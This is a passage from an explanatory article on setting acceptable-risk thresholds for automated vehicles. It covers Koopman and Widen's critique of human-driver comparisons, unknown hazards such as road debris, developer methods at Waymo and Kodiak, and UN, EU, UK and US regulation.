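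Koopman and Widen accept that an automated vehicle should be no more dangerous than a human driver, but they say this is not enough. Their first objection is that the comparison can credit the automation with benefits that come from the car's other safety equipment. They cite an analysis of early users of one automated driving feature, whose estimated crash rate was 11 percent higher with the feature on than off. Those cars still did much better than the average American car, which is older and lacks features such as automatic braking. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy" because the modern safety equipment offsets the harm that the automation adds.

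Risk can also shift from one group to another even when total deaths fall. The transport researcher Noah Goodall imagines an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The public may not accept it, even though it saves a net 900 lives. Construction workers could face the same added risk as those pedestrians if a perception network has trouble recognizing people in yellow clothing.

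Koopman and Widen would hold a computer driver to the same negligence standard as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible. In court, 40 years of careful driving does not excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills someone. For the mattress, this standard would mean asking whether a careful person would have seen it and braked, however safe the fleet is on average.

Finally, they expect people to object to a recurring pattern of harm that a design change could prevent, even if total harm has fallen. American recalls already work this way. Tesla had to recall cars that rolled slowly through stop signs, and NHTSA did not weigh that behavior against the cars' overall safety. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines an extreme case in which automation cuts American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but all 10,000 victims are children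 hit in school-zone crosswalks by speeding robotaxis that ran a red light.

Koopman proposes setting a separate minimum for each concern, so that a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on another. The vehicle must do at least as well overall as comparable human-driven vehicles, and must also obey traffic rules, drive defensively and not raise the risk for any identifiable group. Once it meets every minimum, further improvement is welcome but not required for release.

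Koopman and Widen trace the opposing view to a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, which popularized the idea of deploying automated vehicles once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers. If all American driving were automated at that level, about 4,000 fewer people would die each year, and each year of waiting for something better would forgo that reduction. Someone who holds this view can answer Goodall's example by saying that the 1,000 occupants who survive are as real as the 100 pedestrians who die, although nobody can name the survivors, and that a rule that keeps the vehicle off the road therefore causes 900 more deaths.

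That reply is strong if the improvement is certain. But showing a 10 percent reduction in deaths with 95 percent confidence would take roughly 20 billion miles of driving, so the decision to deploy has to rely on a prediction. If the prediction is slightly too optimistic, the vehicle will cause more deaths than it prevents. A much larger safety margin would make deployment easier to justify, and the public may want one anyway. In a 2018 survey by Liu and colleagues, which Koopman and Widen cite, people found a vehicle tolerable if it was four to five times as safe as a human driver and broadly acceptable only if it was 100 times as safe.

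For unknown hazards, a developer needs to check both the total number of deaths and the patterns within it, because either check alone can miss a problem. Debris causes only 0.3 percent of road deaths, so a vehicle could cause 30 times as many debris deaths as human drivers and 20 percent fewer deaths of all other kinds, and still be 11 percent safer overall. The total would hide a serious failure that one better detector might correct. A rule against recurring patterns should catch this failure, since collisions with debris are easy to group together. But deaths from many unrelated hazards form no pattern, so only the total would reveal them. Koopman makes a related point about recalls, which can miss a car that crashes more often than others for no identifiable reason.

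### What developers disclose

Developers publish more about their methods than about the limits they set on acceptable risk. Waymo (2020) describes how it decided that a particular version of its system was ready for a particular service. Its engineers analyzed hazards, tested the software in selected scenarios and ran large simulated deployments based on recorded drives. They measured how well the system avoided crashes, completed trips and followed traffic rules. A safety board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams resolved open issues. The company approved a release when it judged that the vehicles would create no "unreasonable risks to safety".

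The simulated deployments could reveal problems nobody had listed, because they replayed what the cars had encountered. But Waymo describes its goal as handling normal traffic and difficult scenarios "that we have reason to expect may occur", which covers debris on a motorway but arguably not a rolling paddling pool. The last step combined the test results with "careful safety and engineering judgment", and an outsider would need the evidence the board saw to check that judgment. Waymo published a paper on its safety case in 2023 and release guidelines in 2025, so its current procedure may differ.

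Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, describes a more numerical method, probabilistic risk assessment, which it adapted from aerospace and nuclear power. According to Smith's *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, the company estimates how often a truck meets each type of scenario, how likely a collision is in that scenario and how severe it would be. It then compares the resulting collision rates with those of human drivers in similar conditions.

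Kodiak's method assigns a high risk to a poorly tested scenario until it has been tested properly. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose the team begins by treating every collision probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. After *n* simulated encounters without a collision, the expected probability is 1/(*n* + 2). For a mattress on the road, eight encounters without a collision give 10 percent. If the truck meets one mattress per 10 million kilometers, the expected rate is one collision per 100 million kilometers, which would use up the entire limit in the earlier examples. After 998 encounters without a collision, the expected rate falls to one per 10 billion kilometers.

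This is a sensible incentive, and a team would find it harder to neglect mattresses under Kodiak's method than under one that counts only observed failures. But the penalty applies only to listed scenarios, unless the team adds an allowance for unlisted ones.

Kodiak searches for missing scenarios with a simulation tool called BreakPoint, which inserts realistic errors into the signals inside the driving software and looks for combinations that cause a collision. The tool could delete an object from the list for three seconds and show that the truck hits it, even if no one had thought of a mattress. Finding out how often real objects cause that error would be harder, and the risk estimate depends on that rate. In Smith's example, BreakPoint took minutes to find an error in the estimated speed of stalled vehicles that the company would have expected to meet once in tens of thousands of miles.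 That hazard is useful to find early, but it is hundreds of times as common as the mattress.

Smith presents the two tools as a way to shrink ISO 21448's area of unknown hazardous scenarios. The article gives no collision rates, release threshold or estimate of the risk remaining in that area, so readers can judge whether the method makes sense but not whether the truck was safe enough to release.

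### What regulators require

The rules that the United Nations vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 come in two versions with the same technical content. One, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. It is not yet in force, and takes effect six months after the notification of 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object (United Nations, 2026). The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country decides whether to adopt it into national law.

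Under the UNECE's draft global regulation, a vehicle must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports. The manufacturer argues in a safety case that the vehicle meets this standard. The draft contains no quantitative performance requirements, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

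Draft guidance for the UN rules leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they define the competent and careful driver. A proposal summarized by GlobalAutoRegs lets them use accident data for a population of drivers, a standard of behavior or a combination, without presuming that any of these is better. A fleet that overlooks mattresses might pass a comparison of crash rates, but a vehicle that drives straight into a mattress in daylight would fail a comparison with what a careful driver would do. The UN rules therefore leave it partly to the manufacturer and the approval authority to settle Koopman and Widen's dispute with their opponents.

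The UN rules deal with unknown hazards mostly by implication. According to Sidley, the safety case has to show that any residual risk is below the unreasonable level, which logically includes the risk from hazards nobody has identified. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in service and use what they learn to update their list of hazards. But AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a supplier's summary, describes the safety goal as preventing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries. A manufacturer could use that wording to leave out an object as hard to foresee as a paddling pool, but probably not a more foreseeable one such as a mattress. Neither summary mentions a separate argument about unknown hazards, so the approval authority may decide whether a manufacturer has to make one.

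The draft guidance lists GB/T 43267, China's national standard on the safety of the intended functionality, among its references for implementation. The reference was at first in square brackets, which one proposal would remove. This would make the subject of ISO 21448 an official reference but not a requirement. The working group on the UN rules also has the subject on its agenda for a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

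The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 is closer to the language of ISO 21448. In the passage quoted by Salem and colleagues, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, derives validation targets from them and uses these to evaluate the residual risk in the ODD. The regulation's recitals require documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks "in the relevant scenarios" throughout its life. A company that has followed ISO 21448 could reuse much of its work, including its argument about unknown scenarios. The approval authority would still have to decide whether an unlisted scenario can count as relevant.

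Koopman and Widen say that British regulators mainly use the first of the four principles, as low as reasonably practicable. They also describe a 2022 report in which Britain's Law Commissions proposed two routes to authorization, one through international approval and the other through evidence of "at least an equivalent level of safety". The Commissions also recommended against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, so the idea that a lower total risk is not enough had some official support in Britain before Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

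The United States has no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems and does not approve vehicles before sale. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the differing state rules with a federal framework. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA has been pursuing regulatory relief for manufacturers.

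NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a docket on 31 July 2026 and will accept comments for a year. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the updated guidance may include a chapter on safety cases. Such a chapter could recommend that developers state how much of their accepted risk comes from unknown hazards, but they would be free to decline.
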